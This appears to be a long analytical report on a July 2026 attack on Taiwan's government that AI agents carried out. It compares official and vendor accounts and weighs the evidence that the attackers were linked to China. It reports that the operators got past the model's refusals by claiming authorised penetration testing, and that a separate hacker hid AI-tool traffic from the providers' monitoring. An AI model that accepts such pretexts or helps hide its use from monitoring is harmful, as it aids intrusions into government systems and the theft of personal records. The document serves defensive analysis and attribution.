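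Dream didn't report how many AI models the hackers used. One model can run all eight agents, just as one web browser can have eight pages open. TechRadar's article says the attack used eight open-source AI models, which confuses the agents with the models that run them.

Tenable makes a more serious mistake about the source of its figures. Its opening summary says the Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack in which agents mapped 21 systems, got into 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 records. The ministry confirmed that an attack had happened but gave none of those figures. Further down the page, Tenable notes that only Dream has published a technical analysis of the archive. A reader who sees only the summary would think that two parties had counted separately and reached the same totals.

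Many reports round the figure of 2,564 records to 2,500. Both numbers are minimums, because the hackers may have taken records that Dream never saw.

### The missing model and the missing indicators

Dream's researchers could not determine which language model the agents used. The two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both work with many models, so their names don't identify it. Several news outlets nevertheless reported that the hackers used open-source models, including CyberScoop in its first sentence. The idea may come from the opening of Dream's post, part of which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Dream writes there that capable models are increasingly available as "open weights", meaning that anyone can download and run them. This is a general observation about the technology and doesn't identify the model used in this attack.

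According to SecureWorld, the model at first refused some of the steps, so the operators invented the story about penetration testing. The refusals show only that the model had some safety training, which commercial models and many downloadable models have.

Whether the operators used a company's service or ran a model on their own machines would matter a good deal to an investigator. A company that runs a model for its customers may hold account details, payment records and the operators' instructions, and it can close the account. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic could stop an AI-run espionage campaign in 2025 because the hackers were using its service. If the operators in July ran a model on their own machines, no company has such records, and the archive may be the fullest record of the attack that anyone other than the operators has.

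Dream also published no technical indicators, such as the network addresses the attackers used or the digital fingerprints of their files. Without them, a neighbouring government can't easily check whether the same hackers have been in its systems, and another security company can't compare this attack with earlier ones.

Dream may have told the victim more than it told the public. Lagonsin reports that Dream notified the affected bodies through national computer emergency response channels, the usual route for passing technical warnings to a government. If Dream sent the indicators or the list of compromised accounts through those channels, Taiwanese officials could have checked Dream's counts against their own login records.

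## What the ministry confirmed and what it left out

Officials in Taipei have not published any comparison of Dream's counts with their own records. The ministry's press release of 13 August contains no figures for the damage, and it fills only four short paragraphs in 謝's report for Newtalk. English-language reports differ slightly from the Chinese, and some of the differences change the meaning.

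### The statement in Chinese

| Subject | Chinese wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 異常攻擊 | An abnormal attack |
| Source | 具明顯境外來源特徵 | Has obvious features of a source outside the borders |
| Method | 駭客操作結合…AI Agent輔助攻擊 | Hackers' operation combined with attack assistance from AI agents |
| Route | 備援、測試等次要系統作為跳板 | Backup, test and other secondary systems as stepping stones |
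| Investigation | 均已完成調查 | Investigation complete on all points (source, methods, extent) |
| Response | 陸續處理完成 | Finished handling, one after another |

The ministry did not say in its release that the hackers had got in. The Chinese word for "attack" covers attempts as well as break-ins, and the release does not mention stolen data. The only hint of damage is the phrase "affected units", which suggests that some agencies had something to repair. Focus Taiwan reported in its headline that the ministry described attacks on government "websites", but the ministry's word was "agencies".

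The ministry said the attack had obvious features of one from outside Taiwan's borders, which is slightly weaker than saying it came from abroad. It didn't specify the features, which could have been anything from foreign network addresses to much stronger evidence.

The description of the method changed most in translation. Blanchard and Satter wrote that the hackers combined "manual operations" with help from AI agents, while Liu's report quotes the ministry as saying "conventional operations". The Chinese has no adjective, only the hackers' "operation", which could mean typing commands into a government server or supervising the agents that did so.

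The sentence about stepping stones is also ambiguous. A stepping stone is a machine that a hacker enters in order to reach others that trust it. Backup and test systems are useful for this because they often hold real data or passwords but administrators watch them less closely. The ministry wrote that AI agents "can" (可) use such systems and can quickly link several methods of attack, which makes attacks fast, cheap and large. Strictly, this describes agents in general. Liu wrote that the agents "were able to" do these things, which makes it a finding about the July attack. Liu's reading is probably right, because the sentence directly follows the results of the investigation and the Institute told agencies two weeks later to take exactly these kinds of system off the internet.

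The ministry also said it had completed its investigation of the attack's source, methods and extent, though that does not necessarily mean it answered every question. At the end of the release, it promised to keep watching for other potential routes of attack, so it had evidently not ruled out having missed some.

### What the release omits

The ministry named none of the agencies and did not say how many accounts or records were involved. It mentioned neither Dream nor any country. It also left out the day of detection, the language model behind the agents, and whether the people in the stolen personnel records had heard about the theft.

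Governments often have good reasons to withhold such details. Naming an agency can attract other hackers to weaknesses it hasn't fixed yet, and publishing a count can show the attackers which of their break-ins the defenders have found. But by 13 August the ministry had said the agencies had finished their work, and Dream had already published the counts. The remaining secrecy did little to hinder the hackers, who knew what they had taken. It mostly affected the public, including government employees who might have wanted to know whether their records had been stolen.

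The ministry didn't mention Dream, which let it avoid accepting or disputing the company's findings. It had a motive to correct Dream's figures if they were much too high, so its silence is some evidence that they weren't. The evidence is weak, because a correction would have required the ministry to publish its own figures.

Several news outlets merged the ministry's account with Dream's. The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* attributes the four-day figure to Taiwan, though only Dream gave it. SecureWorld's headline calls the attack the first "confirmed fully autonomous" one on a government. The ministry confirmed an attack but called the method hybrid. SecureWorld's opening paragraph is more careful, describing a system that appears to have worked with "minimal human steering".

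### The ministry's account and Dream's

| Point | The ministry | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Detected in July, alerts from 20 July | 1–4 July |
| Victims | Government agencies, unnamed | One government, unnamed, with several of its agencies |
| Accounts and records | No figures | 85 accounts, at least 2,564 records |
| Stolen data | Nothing in the release; a leak from a cloud service in the July bulletin | Personnel records, a user database, passwords and keys |
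| Agent programs | OpenClaw; Hermes added in the July bulletin | OpenClaw and Hermes |
| Weaknesses | Backup and test systems; three kinds of website flaw in the July bulletin | Predictable passwords, no second login check, exposed test pages and others |
| People's part | Hackers operated, agents assisted | Agents worked without human direction at each step |
| Origin | Overseas | A Chinese-language operator, no state or group |
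| Discovery | The ministry's monitoring units | Dream's researchers |

Most of the differences between the two accounts are points the ministry didn't address. The accounts conflict, or seem to, only on who discovered the attack and how large a part people played in it.

They also emphasise different weaknesses. According to Lagonsin, employees had passwords derived from their staff identification numbers, a very old problem that the agencies could have fixed. Dream says these passwords gave the agents most of their access, but the ministry didn't mention them. It stressed the speed and low cost of AI agents, which makes the attack sound like a new problem that any government might have.

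The two accounts partly overlap on test systems. Dream found test pages that developers had left on live systems, while the ministry referred to separate test and backup systems. A public summary of the investigation might describe those test pages as separate test systems. The backup systems have no obvious counterpart in press accounts of Dream's analysis.

### One operation or two

Neither party has named the other, so nobody has officially confirmed that they were describing the same attack. The best evidence that they were is the timing and wording of the ministry's release. It appeared the day after the Financial Times report, and in it the ministry said its units had discovered "this" attack (此次). The ministry had never spoken publicly about such an attack before, so "this" most naturally refers to the one already in the news.

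The matching tools are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone can get both programs for free. Still, it's possible but unlikely that an unrelated group used both against Taiwan's government in the month Dream described.

The main reason for doubt is the gap of about 16 days between the last activity Dream recorded and the first alerts. The techniques don't fully match either, since the cloud service and the SQL injection in MODA's July bulletin have no clear counterpart in Dream's findings.

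One explanation covers both problems. The ministry called the events "this wave of attacks" (這一波攻擊), a phrase that suits a campaign better than a single intrusion. If the campaign continued after 4 July, Dream saw only part of it in the archive, while the ministry investigated all of it. The same hackers could then account for the later alerts and the extra techniques. Dream's counts would be minimums for the campaign, and the ministry might know of higher totals.

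The ministry's units may instead have detected a similar but separate attack around 20 July and learned of the earlier one only from Dream, which would be more embarrassing for the ministry. It could then have covered both attacks in one release, and its claim to have detected the attack by itself would be true only of the second. Nothing published rules this out. The text of the first alerts might show which explanation is right, because alerts about the early July attack would presumably have warned agencies about the shared login and the passwords.

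The two accounts very probably concern the same hackers and overlapping events, though it is less certain that they cover the same events from beginning to end.

### What "handled" can mean

Blanchard and Satter write in their opening sentence that the affected bodies "successfully" handled the incident. The Chinese word is 陸續, which means one after another, and the fuller quotation later in their report correctly translates it as "successively". The ministry claimed that the agencies had finished the work, but it did not say the work had gone well or give any standard for judging it.

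Handling an incident can include disconnecting a server, changing passwords, fixing a security weakness, removing the hackers' programs and filing the required reports. None of these steps gets copied data back from the hackers, so how much an agency can repair depends on what they took.

- **Passwords and keys.** An agency can replace them. If the agencies did so only after the first alert, the hackers had at least 16 days in which to use them.
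- **Details of internal networks.** These stay useful to a hacker until the agency rearranges its systems, which can take years.
- **Personnel records.** An agency can't replace its employees' names and histories. Criminals can use them to impersonate colleagues, and a list of people who work for a justice ministry would interest a foreign intelligence service for a long time.

If the stolen records include staff identification numbers, the hackers can work out the password of anyone who still follows the old, predictable pattern. To solve this, the agencies would have to abolish the pattern for everyone and add a second login check, not just reset 85 accounts. The ministry hasn't disclosed whether they did either.

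The hackers may also have used the stolen keys to set up other access that nobody has found. According to Security Affairs, Amir Becker of Dream argued that governments should always assume hackers are already inside their systems. In its April bulletin, MODA's Administration for Cyber Security had already told security chiefs to concentrate less on preventing every attack and more on recovering quickly.

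By that standard, "handled" may be a fair description. The agencies presumably closed the weaknesses they knew of and got their systems working normally. The word is misleading only if readers think it means the hackers took nothing.

### How autonomous the attack was

Becker called the July attack autonomous from end to end. He told CNN, in Liu's report, that the attacker "strategizes, learns, and adjusts on its own". Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the island's internet addresses, believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack against a government. He said AI had gone from helping hackers with parts of their work to playing the main role.

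The ministry described hackers assisted by AI agents. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the code security company Semgrep, also warned against exaggeration. "There's still a human in there somewhere," he told Blanchard and Satter. Somebody had to choose the victim, set an objective and instruct the system.

These speakers disagree much less once an attack's goals are separated from its steps. The goals include whom to attack, what to look for and when to stop. The steps include which system to probe next, which password to try and whether a suspected weakness is real.

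Tenable describes a step that the agents chose themselves. They found a link in the code of the government's web portal to a documentation site, which hosted the guide to connecting services to the government's shared login. They followed the link and collected the documentation. Dream called this a fully autonomous decision, meaning that no person had told the agents to look there. Somebody else had still selected the government that the agents were trying to get into.

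None of these speakers claims that the agents chose Taiwan themselves. Tenable reports that an operator assembled the system from the two agent programs and added the part that ranked its options. Thomas's objection is therefore consistent with nearly everything Dream found in the files, and conflicts only with terms like "end-to-end" and "fully autonomous". Even Dream may have been more cautious in writing, since CyberScoop's headline puts "near-autonomous" in quotation marks.

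The ministry's description may also fit, depending on what the hackers' "operation" involved. If they set up and supervised the agents, the ministry and Dream were describing the same thing with different emphasis. If the hackers carried out some of the break-ins by hand, Dream's account is wrong or incomplete.

Dream and the ministry also had different evidence. Dream had the agents' own files, which would contain little trace of a person typing commands on another computer. The ministry had the records of government systems, where it can be hard to tell a person from a program. The ministry may have noticed human activity that Dream could not see, such as operators returning after 4 July with the stolen passwords, or it may have assumed human activity that never took place.

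Lagonsin's summary of the research describes the agents as working "without human direction at each step", so they may still have received some direction between steps. Press accounts of Dream's analysis don't include the most useful information, which would be how often the operators intervened during the four days and for what purpose.

Huang's claim that this was the first such case is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes hackers who built a similar system in 2025 around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude divided complex attacks into small technical tasks and gave them to sub-agents, which carried them out without direct human involvement. Much as in Taiwan, people set the goals and the system automated the steps.

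A group that the security company Trend Micro tracks as SHADOW-AETHER-040 also broke into six government entities in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent supported the group from the first break-in to moving between machines inside the networks, and in some cases the hackers stole the data they wanted. If Huang excludes these attacks because the agent only "supported" the hackers, the July attack may not count as "fully automated" either. It is safer to call the July attack an unusually well-documented case in which agents chose most of the steps.

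"The limit on an operation like this used to be people," Becker said in a comment that Lagonsin quotes, adding that such an attack would once have taken a skilled team, a budget and months of work. Automating the steps removes most of that limit, so the attack is important even if the agents didn't choose their own goals. A person still decided to attack Taiwan and remains responsible for it.

### Protective measures before and after the attack

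In the release, the ministry said the government had already established guidelines for protecting against AI threats, and had strengthened the monitoring of agencies' systems and the sharing of threat intelligence between them. The ministry said it would use what it had learned about this attack to improve the government's defences.

The ministry didn't name the guidelines, but some of them probably predate July. In the April bulletin, MODA warned that AI could combine idle systems with obscure flaws that administrators had given low priority. The ministry later described the July attack in similar terms. According to the same bulletin, the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024, which leaves administrators almost no time to install updates.

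The bulletin for June covered the growing number of published software flaws. MODA cited a forecast of about 66,000 for 2026, of which only about 7% were likely to be useful to attackers. Security chiefs can use such figures to decide what to repair first. But an agency could have repaired every flaw that mattered and still have let the agents in, because catalogues of software flaws don't include passwords derived from staff numbers.

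The government was also reorganising its cybersecurity taskforce when the attack took place. The taskforce asked ministries on 9 July to consider forming special groups for new kinds of risk, according to the meeting's minutes (國家資通安全會報, 2026). The Ministry of Digital Affairs would track what each ministry did, and the results would count towards agencies' performance reviews. The taskforce normally meets every six months, but it can hold extra meetings, and in an emergency its convener can approve a special group at once. There appears to be no public record of an extra meeting or special group in response to the July attack.

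Several other programmes deal with weaknesses like those in Dream's account, although they began before the ministry announced the attack. The agents scanned government suppliers, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) minutes of 18 August describe joint audits of 15 important technology suppliers on behalf of 121 agencies. The audits began in May, and the auditors had visited nine suppliers by the end of July. In another programme, opened to software vendors on 1 July, friendly hackers search the government's most important software for flaws, with AI tools if they wish. Only five vendors had signed up by the end of July.

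The clearest response to the attack is the alert that the National Information Sharing and Analysis Center passed on at the end of August. It covers systems in the cloud as well as those on agencies' own premises, and requires three things:

- Agencies must shut down websites and systems that they no longer use.
- They must move test machines, backup systems and jump servers (machines that administrators use to reach other machines) to internal networks, and close services and connections that nobody needs.
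- They must isolate old equipment that can no longer receive security updates, or set a date for replacing it.

The second requirement closely matches what the ministry said about stepping stones, which is the best public evidence that the investigation changed what agencies have to do. But the alert doesn't mention passwords or a second login check, so an agency could meet all three requirements and still be vulnerable to the method that, according to Dream, got the agents into 84 accounts. The Institute may have covered passwords in its alerts from 20 July, but their text is not public.

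The deadline fell around the end of September. Agencies reported the results only internally, so the public can't tell how many met it. The volume of shared threat intelligence doesn't indicate whether the government's defences have improved. The Administration collected 73,650 items in July, the month of the attack, 16,464 fewer than in June.

By November the minister, Lin Yi-jing, was presenting part of the August alert as national strategy. *數發部：台灣政府網路每日平均遭受約280萬次入侵嘗試* (謝, 2026) covers his speech at a cybersecurity conference in Taipei on 4 November, where he said hackers made about 2.8 million attempts a day to break into government networks. The three strategies he listed were using AI for defence, protecting the semiconductor supply chain, and cutting unnecessary network connections.

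AI-assisted attacks continued. On 12 November Chou Chih-ho, deputy head of the Administration for Cyber Security, called them an international trend after a series of incidents at public and private organisations. A 台灣大紀元 headline, *AI加速網攻 逾800萬筆個資外洩* (2026), put the number of leaked personal records at more than eight million. Companies don't have to follow instructions meant for agencies, so this isn't evidence that the government's measures failed. As of early December, the ministry appears to have published no figures on how many exposed systems agencies had taken offline or how many government accounts now required a second login check.

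## The evidence that the attackers were linked to China

Neither Taiwan's government nor Dream has accused China of the July attack. People who suspect China point to the simplified Chinese in the hackers' files, the choice of targets and China's long record of hacking Taiwan. The simplified Chinese is by far the strongest of this evidence, but it bears mainly on who ran the agents and hardly at all on whether a government told them to.

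### Two Chinese scripts

Written Chinese has two standard sets of characters. Mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, as do many Chinese speakers in Malaysia. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use traditional ones. Many characters are identical in both sets, and an educated reader of one can usually follow the other.

According to Tenable, the operators' internal communications were in simplified Chinese and the stolen government data was in traditional Chinese. The language of the stolen data helps to identify the victim, but it doesn't show who the attackers were, because anyone who copied a Taiwanese ministry's files would get text in traditional Chinese.

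The simplified text is some evidence about the operator. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports strong evidence that the attackers "spoke simplified Chinese", typically a sign of people from mainland China. But simplified Chinese is a script, which is much easier to change than a spoken language. Ordinary software can convert a document between simplified and traditional characters in seconds.

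A person who writes simplified Chinese probably grew up in mainland China, because it has about 1.4 billion people and the other places where simplified characters are common have a few million Chinese readers between them. But that person may have left years ago. A home internet connection or a server bill would be more direct evidence of where the operator was in July, and nobody has published such evidence.

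Accounts differ on where the traditional characters appeared. Tenable and Security Affairs mention them only in the stolen data. SecureWorld reports that the hackers' own documents also switched between scripts, with simplified Chinese in internal status reports and traditional Chinese in analysis of the target. If that is right, whoever or whatever wrote those documents used both scripts, and the mix can't be explained simply by a mainland hacker writing in simplified Chinese and stealing Taiwanese files written in traditional Chinese.

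### Who wrote the simplified Chinese

The archive came from a system of AI agents, so some of its text is likely to be the work of a language model. An instruction that a person typed shows a language that the person can write. A report from an agent shows only what the model produced, and several things affect that:

- **The request.** A model normally answers in the language in which someone addresses it.
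- **The material.** An agent that has just read a long document in traditional Chinese may carry on in traditional Chinese.
- **The training data.** Far more Chinese text online is simplified than traditional, so a model with no other hint tends to write simplified characters.

Press descriptions of the simplified Chinese text don't make clear whether people or AI agents wrote it. Tenable calls it "internal operator communications," which suggests people did. SecureWorld mentions "status reports," which agents routinely produce. Security Affairs refers to communications tied to the hacking tool, which could be either. All three are probably describing the same files. If so, an AI agent probably wrote at least some of the evidence for a Chinese operator.

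That text would still be good evidence that somebody on the attackers' side could read Chinese. OpenClaw and Hermes come with English instructions, so without other instructions an agent would most likely report in English. Unit 42 quotes English working notes from a Chinese-speaking hacker's agent, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and doesn't mention translating them. If those are the original words, a Chinese model and a Chinese-speaking owner were not enough to make an agent write in Chinese. In July somebody presumably addressed the agents in Chinese or asked for reports in Chinese, and the obvious reason is that they wanted to read the reports.

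The use of simplified rather than traditional characters is weaker evidence if a model wrote the reports. A hacker in Taipei who typed traditional Chinese would usually get traditional Chinese back, but a model can slip into simplified, particularly in long working files that nobody corrects. A model's habits are therefore most likely to mislead on this distinction, which the press used to place the operator on the mainland. Agents would also naturally switch between the two scripts, as SecureWorld describes, because they could slip into traditional characters when working through Taiwanese documents. A mainland team that quoted those documents heavily would leave much the same mixture.

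The operators told the model that the whole operation was authorised penetration testing. A person must have written that story, so the language it was written in would be better evidence than any number of status reports, but the press hasn't reported which language that was.

Vocabulary can also help identify where a writer is from. Mainland writers call software 软件 and a network 网络, while Taiwanese writers use 軟體 and 網路. A simple converter changes the characters but often keeps the same words, so mainland terms in traditional characters suggest that the text was converted. Typing errors can be just as useful, because most mainlanders enter characters by spelling their sound in Latin letters, most Taiwanese use a separate set of phonetic symbols, and the two methods produce different errors. Models rarely make either kind, so these errors would also help to separate human text from machine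 text. Dream may have checked all this, but published summaries of its work mention only the scripts.

In the Kazakhstan case, the investigators did have the operator's own words. The operator wrote to the agent in Russian and, Antoniuk reports, had connected it to a Telegram bot to send it orders from a phone. A message typed on a phone is much harder to confuse with a model's output.

Dream concluded that the files pointed to a "Chinese-language operator", and the scripts support little more than that. The experts in Liu's report went a little further, saying a link to China was highly probable.

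### The choice of targets

Tenable also thinks the order of the targets matches what Chinese intelligence is known to want from Taiwan. The agents began with a government portal, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies. This argument is plausible but limited. A foreign intelligence service would want a list of justice ministry employees, and a military planner would want to know how the island's energy companies run their networks.

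But Tenable also writes that the agents themselves chose when to expand into new sectors. If so, the order of the sectors reflects how the software ranked its opportunities and is poor evidence of any government's priorities. The operators may have given the agents a list of sectors at the start, which would reveal something about the operators, but nobody has published such a list.

The choice of targets is weak evidence for China. Many kinds of hacker would want to get into a government's shared login system, because it opens so many other systems, and someone hoping to sell access would also scan energy companies. No ransom demand or sale of the stolen records appears to have become public, which counts somewhat against an ordinary criminal. Personnel records and network details are also worth more to a spy than to a fraudster, and China has the most obvious interest in secrets about Taiwan's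 government.

The hacker Unit 42 described shows how misleading a single target can be. The hacker attacked a government body in Malaysia over several days, adjusted the attack to extract as much data as possible, and returned behind proxies that hid the connection. An investigator who saw only that attack would probably suspect an intelligence service. Unit 42 could see the hacker's whole workspace, with attempts against more than 460 targets, and concluded that the hacker was an opportunist. The automated part of the campaign mostly targeted systems in China.

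Dream's files appear to concern one government and organisations connected with it. This is modest evidence of a deliberate interest in Taiwan, because an opportunist would be more likely to have victims in several countries. However, the files would look the same if the operators had kept a separate workspace for each country.

### What 2.63 million attacks a day can show

Many reports of the July attack also mentioned the National Security Bureau's average of 2.63 million Chinese attacks a day in 2025. Blanchard and Satter say the figure covers attacks on key infrastructure. Liu's report and CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers* omit that restriction, so the figure seems to cover the whole island.

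None of these reports explains what the Bureau counts as one attack. At 30 a second, the attacks can hardly be break-ins. They are more likely to be events that a monitoring system can record automatically, such as suspicious connections or failed attempts to exploit a known flaw. If so, a single program that tests thousands of addresses could add thousands to the day's total, which makes the figure a very poor guide to the number of campaigns or hackers.

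At the Bureau's 2025 rate, a 31-day month would bring about 82 million attacks. The Administration for Cyber Security's bulletin for July 2026 lists 83 real incidents. The two counts cover different organisations and years, so the ratio, about one in a million, is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, nearly everything in the Bureau's total must be too minor to resemble an attack in which agents spent four days inside government accounts.

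The reports also don't explain how the Bureau decides that an attack is Chinese. No one could investigate millions of events a day by hand, so much of the sorting must be automatic, perhaps by network address or by resemblance to earlier attacks. Those methods can work well enough for a yearly trend, but they are weaker evidence in a single case because hackers rent and hijack other people's computers.

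The figure is still a reason to think of China early in any investigation of an attack on Taiwan. But to turn it into a probability, an analyst would need to know what share of the serious intrusions into Taiwan's government comes from China, and a count of Chinese attempts doesn't show that. The digital affairs minister's November figure of 2.8 million attempts a day on government networks doesn't help either, because it doesn't break the attempts down by country.

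### The evidence that investigators usually look for

An espionage case from the same month as Taiwan's announcement had much fuller evidence. *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* (Greig, 2026) describes how the security company Bitdefender investigated an infection at one government institution and uncovered an operation that had lasted nearly a year. Bitdefender recovered seven families of malware, five of them new to researchers. At least one strain had links to another espionage group based in China, and several of the network addresses belonged to Chinese telecommunications companies.

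Each of these connects the case to something outside it. Malware resembles older malware because programmers reuse their own code. A server that appears in two campaigns suggests that the same people rented it. Such links can mislead, since hackers trade tools and sometimes share suppliers, but several independent links are hard to explain by chance.

No such connection has been published for the July attack. Dream did not name a malware family or server, or match the operators to any known group. Tenable calls Dream the only source for the attribution and notes that no other company has supported a link to a Chinese state body.

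Some of that evidence may never have existed, because agents using free tools leave less of it. The hackers in July got in mainly by guessing passwords and exploiting badly configured systems, so they had little need for malware that an analyst could compare with older samples. The agents looked up techniques on public websites during the attack, whereas human teams tend to reuse familiar ones. The agents could also work around the clock, so their hours of activity are weak evidence of the operator's time zone.

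Tenable compared the operators behind the Taiwan attack with two other users of AI agents: the hacker Unit 42 described and an extortion operation called JADEPUFFER. All three showed very similar abilities, although Tenable knew of no organisational link, common training or shared servers. It concluded that anyone who uses the free tools ends up working in the same way. A resemblance between two agent attacks is therefore much weaker evidence of a common source than a resemblance between two pieces of custom malware.

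The operators in July did add their own decision engines, which ranked the possible routes into the network. Custom code like this has quirks that could identify it, so finding the same engine on another server would be strong evidence of a connection. Outsiders can't look for it unless Dream publishes the code or a description detailed enough to recognise it by.

### Other investigations of AI agents

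Unit 42's case shows how an investigator can identify an individual who uses common tools. The hacker went by the names knaithe and KnYuan and maintained a public GitHub project that collected news of software flaws from 17 sources, filtered it with DeepSeek and sent alerts through Telegram. Unit 42 used this GitHub activity to place the hacker in Zhuhai, a city in southern China. The free agent program did not help identify the hacker.

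To avoid leaving traces, the hacker had also switched off a setting that identifies Claude Code's traffic, limited what OpenAI's Codex stored, and sent requests to both through a third party. OpenAI still flagged and disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign.

The operator behind the July intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry remains unidentified. That case and Taiwan's both involved Hermes and an Asian government in the same month, but these similarities are not enough to show that the same group was responsible. They would also link the Russian-speaking operator in the Kazakhstan case to that group.

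Later in the summer, Cyber Security News (2026) reported a campaign in which hackers used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model for separate parts of the work. Hunt.io's researchers found it by investigating control servers for the TencShell malware, which another company had documented in May. The servers led them to an open directory containing victims' source code, the operators' logs and simplified Chinese documentation. The language pointed to a Chinese-speaking operator, as it had in Taiwan. Researchers also had a public connection to infrastructure they had studied before, which was missing in the Taiwan case.

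Anthropic made the strongest claim about any of these cases. In November 2025 it said it was highly confident that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code in a spying campaign, according to Sabo (2025), in *Anthropic Says Chinese Hackers Used AI to Attack 30 Organizations*. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a small number of them. CFR's *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* gives Anthropic's estimate that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work by themselves.

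Anthropic ran the model the hackers were using, so it could see their instructions, accounts and targets, and follow the campaign from one victim to the next. Dream had the files from one operation after it had happened, and it had no supplier to ask for account records because the model was unidentified.

The account data doesn't by itself show that a state was in charge, and the public can't check how Anthropic inferred a government sponsor from the operators' behaviour. It is still reasonable to give Anthropic's judgement weight, because the company saw so much of the campaign. But the similarity between the two systems isn't enough to extend that judgement to the Taiwan attack, because by July 2026 anyone could have read about the earlier campaign and copied the idea.

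| Case | Evidence about the operator | Investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Simplified Chinese in working files | Chinese-language operator |
| Thailand's finance ministry, July 2026 | Logs of the agent's work | Unidentified |
| Zhuhai hacker | Online aliases, GitHub projects, full workspace | Opportunist based in Zhuhai |
| Silent Lynx, November 2026 | Server traced to a known group, messages in Russian, Kazakh home connections | Ties to Kazakhstan, with medium confidence |
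| SilkParasite | Related malware, Chinese telecom addresses | Espionage group based in China |
| TencShell campaign | Known control servers, simplified Chinese documents | Spies linked to China |
| Anthropic's 2025 case | Activity on Anthropic's own service | Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence |

### Spies, contractors, freelancers or a planted clue

The operators may have worked for a Chinese intelligence or military service. Their apparent interest in one government and the kind of data they took both fit this explanation. The free tools and weak passwords don't count against it. A well-funded service can use OpenClaw to avoid exposing expensive malware of its own, and a spy has no reason to use a rare technique where an easy one works. A professional service might be expected to guard its files better, but this is only a mild objection because an agent can expose its owner's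 files by accident, as the Zhuhai hacker's did.

Tenable considers a contractor close to the state or a "patriotic hacker" the most likely culprit, with state sponsorship a close second. Its leading explanation leaves open whether Beijing was behind the attack, because a contractor following a ministry's orders would in effect be working for the state, while a patriotic hacker acting out of conviction would not, even if officials were pleased.

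In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking sometimes at the request of Chinese agencies and sometimes on the company's own initiative, in the hope of selling them the results. If the July operators worked in the second way, the state might have ended up with the stolen records without having ordered the attack. Nothing public in the hackers' files would distinguish this from an attack the state had ordered.

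It is more plausible now than it would have been a few years ago that a private hacker carried out the attack. An expert quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* argued that one operator can now potentially direct the equivalent of a whole offensive team. Later cases support this. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 operations in 16 days from one exposed server and reached 48 systems. The lone hacker whom Acronis investigated ran 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. So the scale of the July attack no longer implies that many people took part. The careful engineering Dream saw in the system suggests a skilled and patient attacker, but that could still be one person.

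Private attackers could also have been outside China. A Malaysian criminal or a mainland emigrant in Canada might write simplified Chinese. Taiwan has its own hackers, and Acronis traced its case to one of them. The ministry found that the July attack came from overseas, which makes a Taiwanese operator unlikely if that finding rested on more than foreign network addresses.

Tenable also considered the possibility of a false flag, in which somebody plants evidence to incriminate another party. A hacker who knew no Chinese once needed a good translator to fake a convincing set of working notes, but can now tell AI agents to write every report in simplified Chinese. Such text is therefore easier to fake than an investigator might assume from older cases.

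The rest of the archive still makes it unlikely that the Chinese text was planted. A forger would have had to expose the stolen data and the entire method of attack, with no guarantee that anyone would find them. The forger would also have gained little, because the language alone doesn't incriminate anyone in particular, and the archive appears to lack more specific clues, such as the name of a Chinese military unit or malware from a known Chinese group. A simpler explanation is that the attackers used Chinese because they could read it and left the files exposed by mistake.

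### How far the language moves the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how much the language clue can change an analyst's estimate of who was responsible. Suppose that, before learning what language the files are in, she gives a 30% chance to a Chinese-speaking operator working for the Chinese state, 20% to a Chinese-speaking operator working privately, and 50% to an operator who doesn't write Chinese.

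She then asks how likely simplified Chinese reports would be under each explanation. A state team might take slightly more care to hide its language, so she puts the chance at 85% for the state and 90% for the private operator. Someone who doesn't write Chinese would leave such reports only as a trick or by an odd accident, so she puts that chance at 3%. She multiplies each explanation's starting figure by its chance, then divides each result by the sum of the three products, which is 45%.

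| Explanation (all numbers invented) | Before the clue | Chance of the clue | Product | After the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese speaker, working for the state | 30% | 85% | 25.5% | 56.7% |
| Chinese speaker, working privately | 20% | 90% | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| Operator who doesn't write Chinese | 50% | 3% | 1.5% | 3.3% |

The clue raises the odds that the operator writes Chinese from even to 29 to 1. It barely changes the odds of a state operator rather than a private Chinese-speaking one, which were 1.5 to 1 and are now about 1.4 to 1.

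The probability of the Chinese state still nearly doubles, from 30% to 57%, which is probably why the clue seems to implicate Beijing. The increase comes entirely from nearly ruling out operators who don't write Chinese, which also raises the probability of private Chinese speakers from 20% to 40%.

Suppose the analyst remembers how easily agents can write Chinese on request, and raises the 3% to 15%. The chance of a Chinese-speaking operator falls from about 97% to 85%. The odds of a state operator versus a private one stay at 1.4 to 1, because neither of those rows has changed.

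To tell a state team from a private hacker, she would need a different kind of clue, such as a server that an espionage group had used before. If a state team were ten times as likely as a private hacker to use that server, finding it would raise her odds of a state team from 1.4 to 1 to about 14 to 1, but the public evidence includes no such server.

Her estimate of whether the state was involved therefore depends mostly on her starting odds. An analyst who began at 9 to 1 in favor of a state operator over a private one would end at 8.5 to 1, because the language is almost no help in telling the two apart. The millions of attacks the Bureau has reported and China's known interest in Taiwan affect the starting odds. Both are legitimate reasons for suspicion, but neither comes from the July attack.

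### How "suspected" turned into "China launched"

News outlets made claims of very different strength from the same evidence, most of them within about a day. The table below orders the claims roughly by strength rather than by time, because the outlets didn't necessarily copy one another.

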